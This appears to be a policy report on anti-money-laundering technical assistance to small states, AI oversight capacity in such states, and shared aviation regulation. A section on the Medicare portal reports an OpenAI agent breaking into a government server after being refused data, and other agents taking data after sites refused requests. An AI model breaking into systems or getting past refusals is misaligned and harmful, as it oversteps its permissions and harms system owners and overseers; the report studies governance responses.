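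These are sensible changes, but they depend on knowing where the risk is low. One of the 11 outcomes measures how well a country understands its risks, and nine of the 30 jurisdictions, including all six in sub-Saharan Africa, were rated "low" on it. Yet six of the nine had a good technical rating on Recommendation 1, meaning they had largely met the formal requirements for assessing risk. Such countries are allowed to relax their rules but have little evidence of where they should.

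The FATF's rules accept an analysis by a bank in place of one by the government, but banks have little reason to provide it. A regulator is much more likely to fine a bank for accepting a launderer as a customer than for turning away a villager without an identity card. Supervisors also face a risk, since an assessor can mark them down for a weak exemption. The safest course for both is to apply the full rules to everyone, which the FATF now wants to discourage.

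A weak state can probably use the relief for simple products. A supervisor in Dili can conclude without a national study of terrorist financing that a child's savings account holding a few hundred dollars is low-risk. The supervisor could limit balances and transfers, accept a letter from a school or village chief as identification, and ask banks to report anything above the limits. The FATF's examples of lower risk include limited services for people who lack access to banks.

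Charities and cross-border payments are harder, because the supervisor would need to know who sends the money, who receives it and which groups operate nearby. The financial intelligence unit is supposed to supply that knowledge, but it cannot if it has too few staff to analyse the reports it receives. Countries with understaffed units will benefit less from the 2025 changes than middle-income countries with good data, unless assessors accept a regional body's analysis of risks that several of its members share.

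## Does technical assistance build lasting capacity?

Most governments with too few supervisors and investigators ask for outside help. The help usually leaves behind better laws and often better tools for inspecting banks. It is much less likely to leave enough people who know how to use them, partly because trained officials move to other jobs. Most of the evidence comes from the providers and from evaluators they hired, who rarely follow a country for long after a project ends.

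### Who gives the help

Oomes, Corte Coi and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism Thematic Fund*, an evaluation that the IMF commissioned from a Dutch consultancy, count at least ten international and national providers, plus many private consultants. The main ones have different strengths:

- The IMF is strongest on bank supervision and on links between financial crime and the wider economy. It runs about 40 assistance projects a year, according to the IMF, and pays for most of them from a trust fund that donors have supported since 2009.
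- The World Bank helps countries assess their own risks, and one of its officials said it had worked with 120 countries on its method.
- The UN Office on Drugs and Crime works mainly with police, prosecutors and judges.
- Germany, Australia, New Zealand, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom run or fund their own assistance. The US Treasury did too, but its programme was on hold in July 2025.
- The regional bodies mostly run training sessions and try to match their members with donors.

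Pacific states get help from several providers at once. New Zealand funds a programme that supports the APG secretariat's work with small members. The IMF has a separate project to help Samoa, the Solomon Islands and Tonga keep their links with foreign correspondent banks by improving their laws and supervision. Tonga enacted its new law in the year to April 2026, according to the IMF's *AML/CFT Thematic Fund Phase III Sixth Annual Report* (2026).

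### Laws, training, advisers and shared systems

The form of the help largely determines what is left when the provider goes home.

| Form | Example | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting laws | IMF staff helped Suriname correct a bill that had left out several of their main proposals, and parliament passed it in November 2022 | A law, even if everyone who worked on it leaves |
| Training | The IMF taught Guyana's officials how to show assessors that their system works, using mock interviews | Skills, for as long as the trainees stay |
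| Advisers | An IMF adviser helped Malawi's central bank review its inspection tools and manuals | Tools and working habits |
| Shared systems | The German-funded platform for financial intelligence units in eastern and southern Africa | A service for several countries, if someone maintains it |

The examples from Suriname and Guyana come from the IMF's *AML/CFT Thematic Fund Phase III Third Annual Report* (2023). The Suriname case shows that help with drafting takes more than sending a text. Shortly before its visit, the IMF team learned that the National Assembly was debating the wrong version of the text, and it had to use the visit to run a drafting workshop.

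Each of the IMF's long-term advisers covers a region rather than a single ministry. In the year to April 2026 the adviser for English-speaking Africa worked with Botswana, Malawi, Tanzania and Uganda, and in Tanzania brought in central bankers from four other African countries to help teach. Sharing one salary across several countries is sensible, but a supervisor who needs daily guidance will not get it.

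The design of a tool also affects whether a country can keep using it without help. A national risk assessment is a government's study of where its money-laundering dangers lie. Under the IMF's method, the authorities supply data and IMF staff run it through a model that is not freely available. Oomes and colleagues warn that the result can look like a black box to the officials who have to use it. The World Bank's method is probably less thorough, but anyone can download it, including the formulas, so a country has a better chance of repeating the exercise by itself. The evaluators would leave low-capacity countries to the World Bank's method. The IMF has since begun to simplify its method.

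Help with laws lasts best and is also the cheapest to deliver. Drafting works well by video call and email, but teaching complicated new ideas usually requires a visit, so providers have to spend most on the help whose results are least secure. Oomes and colleagues estimate that a one-week visit costs about US$15,000 more per person than the same work online. One five-day mission cost over US$12,000 a day.

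### How the APG matches needs to donors

The APG tries to turn an evaluation into a list of tasks that a donor could fund. A report usually contains more key recommended actions than a small government can attempt at once, so the secretariat helps the government put them in order, assign each one to an agency and set dates. It calls this process strategic implementation planning. Alongside its annual meeting, the APG also runs a technical assistance forum where members can explain their needs to donors.

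This gives a donor a reason to fund the most urgent job instead of the one it prefers. The weak point is timing. Timor-Leste, for example, waited nine months for its planning visit.

There are reasons to expect weaker coordination in Central Africa than in the Asia-Pacific. Canada, Japan and South Korea are both members of the APG and donors to the IMF trust fund, and Australia and New Zealand are also APG members with aid programmes. GABAC has no donor government among its members, so its secretariat has to find donors elsewhere. Its set of recipients is also more complicated, because a regional commission supervises the banks of all six countries in the Central African monetary union. When Cameroon agreed an action plan with the FATF, part of the work fell to regional supervisors that Cameroon does not control. Help also arrived late. The IMF trust fund's donors approved an adviser for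 French-speaking Africa in February 2023, but the adviser only started around mid-2024. Figures on how many requests each body places with a donor would be a better test of coordination.

Even where providers meet regularly, coordination depends a lot on personal contacts. Oomes and colleagues heard of a country that accepted training on crypto-asset businesses from two organisations, because both offers were free and it wanted to see whether the second was better. In another country, the IMF and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime were both training judges and prosecutors. An IMF official complained that another provider had started work in a country within weeks of a coordination meeting at which nobody mentioned the work.

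Providers tend to think the recipient should prevent such overlaps, but a government gains little by refusing free training, and the official who would coordinate the donors may be the one attending the courses. The IMF has built a dashboard that lists each provider's projects by country and topic, and by mid-2025 it had data from the World Bank, the UN office and the Asian Development Bank. The dashboard was still a pilot in 2026, and the IMF was exploring whether to let contributing agencies use it.

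### The trust fund's money

The third phase of the IMF's trust fund began in late 2020 and ends in April 2027. By April 2026, 12 donors had pledged US$37.8 million to it, compared with an original budget of US$30.7 million. In the latest year Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Luxembourg and Saudi Arabia all added money. In 2027 the IMF will replace the fund with a new one that also covers anti-corruption work and has about as much money for work against money laundering as the current fund.

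The IMF says that other providers of technical assistance, especially UN agencies, are finding it harder to raise money and that governments are turning to the IMF instead. It received 48 new requests in the year to April 2026.

Yet the IMF's spending from the fund fell by 40% that year, from US$7.1 million to US$4.3 million, and the fund ended the year with US$8.1 million in cash. The projects covered 45 countries, at an average of roughly US$95,000 per country. The IMF says spending fell because its staff had to move to urgent projects outside the fund, some of which the countries paid for themselves, and because it struggled to fill adviser posts. Three of the five advisers had retired, and their posts were vacant at the end of April.

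The IMF, like the states it was trying to help, was short of staff. The shortage also affected the quality of evaluations. The IMF had set aside US$535,000 to help the regional bodies produce better reports, but by April 2026 it had spent only US$30,000 and was proposing to cut the budget by a third. Staff incentives were also a problem. An IMF official told the evaluators that technical assistance was "the poor cousin of other workstreams", and one set of recipients waited up to six months for a delayed project.

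### What the evaluations measured

In November 2018, the IMF's directors were waiting for an outside evaluation of the fund's second phase (IMF 2019). The evaluators reported in 2019 on projects from May 2014 to April 2018. They rated relevance, efficiency, effectiveness, sustainability and impact, among other criteria, as inadequate (1), adequate (2), good (3) or excellent (4).

The IMF summarises the results as positive overall, with the fund rated between good and excellent for its responsiveness to recipients' requests and highly for project design and coordination with others. It gives no separate scores for sustainability or impact, which matter most to lasting capacity. The evaluators also recommended that the IMF give priority to projects likely to reduce money laundering substantially, which suggests that it had not done so consistently.

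The 2025 evaluation of the third phase is more informative. Its scores are probably on the same scale:

| Criterion | Score | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.5 | Whether the help fits the country's needs |
| Coherence | 3 | Whether it fits with other work by the IMF and other providers |
| Effectiveness | 3 | Whether projects meet their targets |
| Impact | 2.5 | Whether they lead to wider change |
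| Efficiency | 2.5 | Whether they are timely and good value |
| Sustainability | 2 | Whether the results last |

Projects were thus better at giving governments what they asked for than at producing lasting results. The IMF's own project records show the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (not achieved) to 4 (fully achieved), projects to bring laws into line with the FATF standards averaged 2.6 and projects on supervision 2.5. Projects to make the whole system effective averaged 2.0, and those to give officials a basic understanding of their own framework averaged 1.6. Many projects were unfinished, so the averages understate their final results, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between the scores for laws and for understanding.

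The more recent figures look better. By April 2026, completed projects had largely or fully achieved 79% of their targets, by the IMF's own ratings. Part of the improvement is that more projects have finished. The targets also vary in difficulty, and Oomes and colleagues found that project managers often defined them so loosely that the starting point was "0" and the goal "1".

Even a careful evaluation of this kind has limits. The evaluators studied five projects in depth, interviewed people involved and received 101 replies to a survey, a response rate of 33%. Of those who replied, 68 worked for the IMF as staff or hired experts, and only 25 had received assistance. The team checked the answers against documents and other interviews, but nearly everyone it heard from had an interest in the fund's success or had received free help from it.

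The larger problem is that nobody knows what the same countries would have done without help. Governments often ask for assistance when an evaluation is near or the FATF has just listed them, which is when they are most likely to change their laws anyway. The fund's evaluators also could not measure whether money laundering had fallen by the end, and they say the fund monitors very little of its long-term impact.

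A better study is possible because the IMF receives more requests than it can meet. The IMF reports that 52 countries and one regional body asked for help or expressed interest in the first year of the current phase. If the IMF scored each request and funded the highest-scoring ones first, a researcher could compare the countries just above the cut-off with those just below. These should be similar apart from the help, so a difference a few years later would be fairly good evidence of its effect. The researcher should count inspections, cases and trained staff still in their jobs rather than new laws, which both groups might well pass. With around 50 applicants, the study could detect only a large effect.

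The fund had no scoring system when Oomes and colleagues examined it, and a donor complained that it was unclear how the IMF chose between requests. The IMF has since revised how it sets priorities, which might make such a study feasible.

### Botswana

The IMF cites Botswana among the successes. The FATF put the country on its grey list in October 2018 and removed it in October 2021, while its good ratings on the FATF Recommendations were rising from two to 32. The IMF says that Botswana made significant reforms, with IMF support, to leave the list.

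The IMF's help focused on supervision. Its staff worked with the central bank and the regulator of insurers and investment firms on tools that rank businesses by risk, so that inspectors visit the riskiest first. This work began in the trust fund's previous phase, and the fund has spent US$573,000 on it since late 2020.

The dates make it hard to credit this project with much of a role in the removal. In April 2023, 18 months after Botswana left the list, the IMF reported considerable progress, but its staff were still reviewing the results of a trial of the central bank's tools. They had only just started on tools for asset managers and had not yet begun on those for securities firms. The FATF had therefore accepted that Botswana had completed its action plan while the country's supervisors were still learning how to decide which institutions to inspect.

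Bhutan helps separate the effect of the aid from that of the listing. It also reached 32 good ratings, though the FATF never grey-listed it, which suggests that a listing is not necessary for legal reform. The trust fund spent US$633,000 there, mostly on assessing risks, but the APG was also requiring Bhutan to report on its progress.

After Namibia's poor evaluation in 2022, IMF staff warned that the country could soon be on the grey list and began urgent work on its laws. The government passed more than 16 laws, and Namibia's ratings rose on 15 Recommendations, but the FATF still grey-listed it in February 2024. The FATF also wants evidence of working supervision and successful cases, which quick legal drafting could not supply.

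Most plausibly, pressure made Botswana's government act, and the aid helped it act faster and with fewer mistakes, especially on technical matters such as the design of supervisory tools. Nobody can say how much faster, but the aid would not have had to achieve much to be worthwhile. Botswana's GDP is about US$20 billion a year, so the lower estimate of a listing's cost, 1.3% of quarterly GDP in lost inflows, would come to about US$65 million a quarter. Lost inflows are not lost income, but even if only a twentieth of that was a real loss to the country, the US$573,000 of aid would pay for itself if it brought removal forward by about 16 days.

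This calculation covers only the benefit of leaving the list, and it is less clear whether Botswana has gained lasting capacity. In the year to April 2026 an IMF adviser was again working there on supervisory tools and penalties, and Botswana made a new request for help. Some of this was probably maintenance, since the FATF had revised its standards in the meantime and any supervisor would need to update its methods. Only a new evaluation will show whether the supervisors use the help they received.

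### Who stays

Staff turnover is the best-documented threat to lasting results, although nobody seems to have measured it. Oomes and colleagues found reports of it in interviews, case studies and survey replies, especially from low-capacity countries. Turnover is a problem for most training of public officials, but it may be worse here because banks also want people who understand money-laundering rules and can usually pay more than a ministry. When a trained official leaves, the provider has to train the replacement from the beginning.

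Even a moderate rate of departure has a large effect over the life of an evaluation round:

trained officials remaining = number trained × (1 − share leaving each year)^years

If a provider trains ten officials and a quarter of those remaining leave each year, about four are left after three years, when a typical project has ended, and fewer than two after six years, when the next evaluation is due. If only a tenth left each year, about five would remain after six years. A donor would therefore achieve more by persuading the government to keep its staff than by running a second course.

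Staff turnover can also help. The IMF's project in South Sudan had been slow because officials took a long time to reply. After the central bank and the financial intelligence unit changed personnel, a more responsive contact arranged a visit within the year.

Some countries have protected their gains better than others. In two of the evaluators' case studies, the IMF team had secured the support of senior officials, but in another it had not. Agencies can protect gains by sharing knowledge beyond one or two people, but the evaluators found this difficult in small countries, where the whole team may be only two people. About a quarter of survey respondents thought that the IMF did too little to make results last. Some IMF staff replied that this was largely beyond their control, especially if a government replaced its staff after a project. That is a fair point, but the IMF does control how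 it divides its money. Oomes and colleagues suggest starting each new phase of a project only when the country has completed the last one, which would at least stop the IMF from paying for skills that are already disappearing.

### Whose priorities

Critics object that assistance follows donors' preferences and the assessors' checklist instead of the country's needs, and there is evidence for both claims. Some donors to the IMF fund have strong views about which countries should benefit. Much of the work prepares governments for their next evaluation, as Guyana's mock interviews did. In another country, the IMF reviewed regulations that largely met the standard and trained central bank staff who were already quite capable, although the country had more serious problems elsewhere. Several recipients said they had too little say in planning their projects.

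The providers reply that every project begins with a formal request from the government and that staff then visit to assess what it needs. Almost all the recipients in the survey considered the help relevant. Avoiding a bad evaluation is also a real need, given what a listing can cost. (Oomes and colleagues overstate that cost when they make this point. They report Kida and Paetzold's estimated falls in capital inflows as ten times their actual size.)

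The reply is only partly convincing. A finance minister who faces a listing will request help with whatever the assessors criticised, even if the ministry would rather spend the time on tax collection. The request shows that the government wants to avoid being listed, but it is little evidence of whether the government would have chosen this reform otherwise. Survey respondents made a similar point about fragile states, where money laundering often ranks below more urgent problems.

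Another criticism is that the money goes to the wrong countries. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, argues that the IMF should concentrate on money laundering that is destabilising, particularly in international financial centres, and should go beyond the FATF standard to promote rules that work. Oomes and colleagues also want more attention to countries where laundering does the most economic damage. They argue that helping a low-risk country improve its ratings does little to reduce illicit money worldwide.

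The IMF has started to give more weight to economic risk when it chooses projects. In 2026 it proposed a US$214,000 project for Cyprus, a financial centre too rich to qualify for official development aid. Countries too rich for such aid would still receive only about 2.6% of the fund's money. Low-income countries have received only 11%, and middle-income countries most of the rest.

If the aim is to reduce laundering, the critics are probably right, and a dollar spent on supervisors in Cyprus may well do more good than one spent in Niue. But the network also requires Niue to apply the standard, however little illicit money passes through it. As long as that requirement stands, the governments that wrote the standard have a reason to help Niue pay for compliance, even if the money prevents little laundering.

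## Which states have no body able to oversee AI, and what would they need to oversee?

Niue has to apply the FATF's 40 Recommendations on financial crime, but no outside body rates its oversight of AI or lists it for having none. Small governments have therefore built AI oversight only when they wanted to or when an aid agency offered to help. Many have some part of it, but it is harder to find out which of them could act if an AI system harmed someone in their territory.

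### Laws, regulators and institutes

Governments use the phrase "AI oversight" for three different things:

- A law on AI, which sets duties for the people who build, sell or use AI systems.
- A regulator, which can demand information, inspect, order changes and impose fines.
- An AI safety institute, which tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without any power over the companies that make them.

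A country can have an AI safety institute without an AI regulator. Australia opened an AI Safety Institute in its industry department in early 2026, before it had a dedicated regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November the government set out plans for a regulator, with mandatory standards and significant penalties, and that the institute would test models. The European Commission fills both roles. It enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models and belongs to the international network of institutes.

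A law does little by itself. Benin's financial investigators have good legal powers but few results, and an AI act would probably achieve just as little in a country where nobody can take a complaint or read a technical file. Where a country has an institute but no regulator, the institute's staff can warn that a model is dangerous but cannot make the company withdraw it.

In many countries older authorities already do part of the work, because AI systems depend on personal data, phone networks and banks.

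| Authority | What it can often do about AI | Where its powers usually stop |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Demand records from whoever runs a system that uses personal data, and order them to stop | Systems that use no personal data, such as one that writes malicious code |
| Telecoms regulator | Block scam numbers, license networks | Models that run on computers abroad |
| Central bank or financial supervisor | Make banks test the software that decides on loans | Firms outside finance |
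| Cybersecurity agency | Receive reports of break-ins, warn other offices, help with repairs | Harm without a break-in, such as unfair benefit decisions |
| Procurement or audit office | Set conditions on the AI that ministries buy | Private use |

The data protection authority is probably the most useful of these, since most systems that make decisions about people process information about them. But some countries do not have one yet. According to the OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), Cambodia was still working on its personal data law when its assessment under a UNESCO method came out.

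El Salvador is further along. It has a National Artificial Intelligence Agency and laws on data protection and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. The agency also helps to advance the national AI agenda, so it may have reasons to welcome developers as well as to restrain them, and its title does not show which role takes priority.

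### What the counts cover

No public register seems to list the states without a competent AI body, so any map has to rely on counts of something else.

The shortest list covers the bodies that can test models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' mission statement of 21 November (2024) named ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same ten members. The network has since met in Seoul and published guidance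 on evaluating models, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* from Britain's AI Security Institute.

Kenya is the only African member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and the only member country that is not high-income. None of the UN's least developed countries belongs. Even if the European Commission's seat counts for the whole European Union, the network leaves out 158 of the UN's 193 member states.

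Membership is only a rough guide to capacity, however. The network admits "government mandated offices" alongside institutes, so a member country may have no laboratory or staff able to test a model. A country can also test models from outside the network. India, for example, announced its own institute in early 2025 but was not on that year's list of members. The network does not count regulators, and it has dropped the word "safety" from its name, which suggests that its members see their role mainly as measurement.

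*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, gives a much larger number. It compared the membership of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none of them. Seven countries were party to all of them, which leaves 68 in some but not all. Computer Weekly names the seven as Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, the members of the G7.

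The 118 are countries absent from other governments' declarations and talks, though people often cite the figure as the number of countries without AI governance. Signing a declaration does not show that a state has a regulator, and a state that signed none may still have a good data protection authority. The advisory body also left out three UN texts, UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. Had it included them, hardly any country would have counted as absent. UN News (2025) was still using the figure a year later, and nobody seems to have repeated the count with newer initiatives.

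Two UN agencies assess countries' readiness for AI. UNESCO launched its Readiness Assessment Methodology in December 2022 to help governments assess their progress in law, skills and institutions. Ten countries had finished reports and 72 more were under way, according to a UNESCO official's tally, apparently from 2025, reported by The Mainstream. That tally is already out of date, because Laos launched its report in January 2026 (UNESCO, 2026). The UN Development Programme had completed 26 assessments by July 2026 and had ten more in progress, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026).

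These assessments are the best evidence on individual countries, but they cannot be combined into a world map. UNDP works where governments ask for help and where its own country programmes have made AI a priority, so a country whose ministry has nobody to write the request may never be assessed. Some countries have probably had both kinds of assessment, so combining the two sets would count them twice. Readiness also covers more than oversight, including whether a country has the skills and connections to use AI at all. A country's readiness could improve while its regulators stayed as weak as before.

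The least developed countries and the smallest island states are the most likely to have no body able to oversee AI. This is an inference from how thinly their governments are staffed, and some will prove to be exceptions. A reliable count would require asking each government who can order an AI system to be stopped, under which law, with how many staff, and when they last did so.

### The work in a country that builds no models

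Only a few companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Governments of countries without such a company have different things to oversee, and most of that work doesn't require the ability to test a frontier model.

The nearest part is the government's own use. Suppose a ministry buys software to find benefit cheats among 100,000 recipients, of whom 1,000 are cheating. The vendor promises that it catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags only 5% of honest people. It will flag 900 cheats and 4,950 honest recipients, so 85% of the people it accuses will be innocent:

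share of flags that are wrong = honest people flagged ÷ everyone flagged = 4,950 ÷ 5,850

An official can check how often the software's accusations are wrong without understanding how it works. If investigators examine about 200 flagged cases at random, they can estimate the share of wrong accusations to within about five percentage points. The office needs the right to see the records, the authority to cancel the contract, and a rule that no ministry may cut off a payment based only on the software's output.

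Fraud is already a crime everywhere, whether or not the caller uses a cloned voice, so a new AI offence would add little. In these cases, as in money-laundering cases, a small state lacks police who can get bank and phone records from abroad while they are still useful. A hotline, a telecoms regulator that can block numbers within hours and banks that can freeze suspicious payments would probably help more than a new offence.

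Foreign models reach a country in two ways, which call for different responses. When people use a model through the cloud, they send requests over the internet to the developer's computers, where the model runs. The developer can keep logs, suspend an abusive customer and change the model for everyone, so a regulator can ask it to act. The company may not respond, because losing the whole market of a country like Timor-Leste would cost it almost nothing. With open weights, the developer publishes the files that make up the trained model, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. No company then sees the requests or can switch the model off, so the regulator can act only against the person who uses it or a local business that offers it to others.

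A country with no AI developers may also host data centres for foreign firms. The electricity company and the planning office will know that a large one is coming, but they may not ask who will rent the machines or for what purpose. A simple licence condition could require the operator to name its large customers and keep a contact who can be reached at night. Checking whether a customer is training a dangerous model is much harder, and the country would probably need outside help.

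The remaining work concerns incidents that begin abroad, when a foreign company's AI system causes damage in a country where the company may have no office. That country's government can hardly prevent these incidents, so it can only make sure that somebody notices them or that the company can reach somebody who will act.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian government health body, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The model was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It ran commands on the server through the public reporting page, read parts of program files and settings, and left a small test file. OpenAI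 found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Government emails and texts, which a minister later tabled in parliament, allowed Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* to reconstruct what followed:

| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
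| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for public security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

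The public heard of the breach on 24 September, when Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained of OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Australia is not a low-capacity state, yet its government learned of the break-in only from OpenAI, the company that had caused it. Services Australia has a 24-hour cybersecurity centre and its own testers, who confirmed the flaw. The country also has a signals intelligence agency that could call OpenAI and a prime minister who could complain to its chief executive. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might not have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

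Australia's AI Safety Institute played no part in the repair. It heard about the breach on the ninth day after the email, the same day a minister's staff asked whether anyone had told it and remarked that they would "get asked". Ordinary cybersecurity work fixed the problem, beginning with somebody reading an inbox. A country that copied the institute but left that inbox unread would lack the part of Australia's system that led to the repair.

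If a law had required OpenAI to notify Australia within three days of recording the incident, Services Australia would have known by about day 57 instead of day 83. The law would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI seems not to have known about the incident until it searched back through billions of training and test runs. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had waited to establish more of the facts, and that it now thinks partial information is better than none. OpenAI said it would welcome mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering.

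Other governments have reason to wonder whether OpenAI's agents accessed their data too. The company has confirmed such access on at least five Australian federal and state websites. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases on the company's disclosure page, most from May or June and most found or disclosed months later. In one, an agent took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site had refused its request. OpenAI has not named the government. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about unauthorised activity and expects its review to take months.

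It is unknown how many of those 100 emails went to addresses that nobody reads. A ministry in a small state may have no security address, or one that belonged to a contractor who left. It may also be unable to tell a real warning from a scam. Services Australia took four days to confirm a flaw, even though OpenAI had described it and offered evidence. In a ministry with two IT staff, the portal could easily have stayed open for months.

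The damage in this case was small, though, and one company's incidents are weak evidence about the whole industry. Anthropic, a rival developer whose agents have also broken into other organisations' systems, told the same inquiry that it knew of no cases involving Australian government websites.

### Can these states wait?

There is a reasonable case for doing nothing yet. The largest risks arise where companies train and test models, and only a few governments have any authority there. After the incidents, OpenAI cut its models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring. Those changes protect Timor-Leste as much as Australia, and officials in neither country could have made them. A poor country also has few people to spare, and an AI unit might take the tax office's best programmer. Countries that rushed through financial-crime laws under pressure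 often failed to apply them.

The argument works well for model testing, since it would be absurd for a government as small as Niue's to build an institute, but it works badly for harms that occur where a system is used. A faulty benefit system cuts off people in the country that bought it, and nobody in California will notice. Waiting also relies on the governments with authority over developers to look after everyone else. The UN warned in 2024 that a few companies in a few countries could impose the effects of AI on most people without giving them any say. Australia's three-month wait gives that warning some support, since even a rich American ally in direct contact with the company came late in the queue.

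A separate argument for acting now is that unregulated states could become havens for developers escaping rules elsewhere. How serious this is depends on what a developer would have to move.

Training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, a lot of electricity and specialist staff, which a weak state can rarely offer. Moving would also bring little relief from rules like the EU's, which apply to companies that sell there wherever they are based. There seems to be no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving to a poor country to avoid AI rules.

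At the other extreme, a person can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model on modest hardware almost anywhere, including in countries with strict laws, so a haven would make little difference to them either.

The argument is more convincing for the cases in between. A business that sells scam tools or fake intimate images needs only some rented servers, a company registration and a government that ignores requests from foreign police. States with weak regulators are attractive to such businesses, whose victims would mostly live elsewhere. The other worrying case is a developer's internal models. Rules that apply to sales may not cover a model that nobody outside the company can buy, such as the agent in the Medicare portal. If rich countries began to regulate internal testing strictly, a wealthy company could rent a data centre in a country that did not. This is still speculation,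 but it is the best reason for states that host large data centres to know who is using them.

A state may become a haven because it lacks regulatory capacity, or because its government chooses lax rules to attract business. Training officials will not change that choice. The shell-company experiment is somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that small offshore centres can enforce a narrow rule when they have a strong reason to.

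A government in Timor-Leste's position could therefore sensibly leave the testing of models to others, but it would be careless to delay work that a few officials can do. It could publish one address for security warnings, send that address to the main AI companies and cloud providers, and have two people check it every day. It could then list the AI systems that ministries already use and give an existing authority the power to suspend them. If a foreign firm proposed a large data centre, the government could write disclosure conditions into the licence before construction began, while the firm still needed its permission.

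## How can states share or borrow the oversight they cannot build?

Timor-Leste can leave the testing of AI models to richer governments only if those governments pass on what they find and someone in Dili can act on it. Small states already depend on outsiders in this way for aircraft and medicines, which mostly come from abroad and are too technical for a small ministry to check alone. They use four methods:

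| Method | Who does the technical work | Who takes the final decision | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | One regulator that several states own | The shared regulator, if the states have delegated that power | Aviation in the eastern Caribbean |
| Outside inspection | Visiting inspectors or advisers | The state | Aviation in the Pacific |
| Reliance | A trusted authority elsewhere | The state | Medicines |
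| Paying for capacity | The state's own staff, with a donor's money | The state | The health Global Fund |

Only pooling can take the decision out of a government's hands, and even then the government remains responsible for the result.

### One aviation regulator for six states

Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, every state, whatever its size, is responsible for overseeing aviation safety within its borders and the safety of aircraft on its register. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, audits how well states do this. It also promotes regional safety oversight organisations, which let governments that lack the resources individually share one set of experts.

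These organisations differ in how much power they hold. Radu (2017), in slides on aviation safety, describes three levels:

- At level 1, the organisation advises and coordinates, and no state formally hands over any task.
- At level 2, it carries out tasks such as inspections under a binding agreement with the states.
- At level 3, the states legally delegate the issuing of certificates, licences and approvals to it.

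The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA) belongs at level 3. Six island states, including Grenada and Saint Lucia, created it through an agreement that they enacted into law. It applies one rulebook, based on ICAO's standards, in all six states. Its own inspectors check compliance, and it signs the certificates. It can sue and be sued, so an airline that objects to a decision can take the authority to court instead of a minister.

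According to MacPhail, who presented the authority's work to ICAO, its inspectors are free from political direction. This is an advantage in a small country, where the minister, the airline's manager and the inspector may well know one another. MacPhail also says that pooling is easier in the eastern Caribbean because the members share a language, a judiciary and a currency. Few other regions have all three.

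The preamble to the authority's founding agreement, quoted in ECCAA (2005), gives it the job of both regulating aviation and "fostering competitiveness in the aviation industry". These duties can conflict, as can the similar pair given to El Salvador's AI agency.

### What the audits found

Pooling has not reliably produced good audit results. Some ECCAA members were among the Caribbean states that fell below the minimum global average in an earlier ICAO audit, according to CARICOM's *Strengthening Regional Aviation Safety and Security Systems aligns with MASA*. An ICAO paper from before 2015 reports that a wider group of eastern Caribbean states was weakest in the qualifications and training of technical staff, where they had not implemented 63% of ICAO's requirements, and in surveillance, where they had not implemented 48%.

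ICAO found more deficiencies when it audited the ECCAA states in 2019. In May 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded their safety rating to Category 2, which means that a country's laws or aviation authority fall short of the international minimum (Flight Safety Foundation, *FAA Downgrades Eastern Caribbean Safety Rating*, 2020). Airlines from a Category 2 country cannot add aircraft or routes to the United States.

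ICAO returned in late 2023 to check what the authority had fixed. St Vincent Times' *ICAO Validation Mission Confirms Progress in Safety Oversight* reports that the results, released in May 2024, put the authority above the regional average in three areas. ICAO audits eight areas, so the authority was probably average or worse in the other five. Comparing a single score from before and after pooling would be more informative, but ICAO has changed its audit method since the authority began, so the comparison would be hard to interpret even if someone compiled it.

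The downgrade also shows a drawback of pooling, since one weak regulator damaged the rating of all six states. Separate authorities might have limited the damage to one or two countries, but they would have needed six sets of inspectors, and shortages were the original problem. Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Is Caricom aviation safety about to take backward step?* traces earlier Caribbean downgrades to too few people and too little money, and says the FAA itself offered to help the region set up a shared safety organisation.

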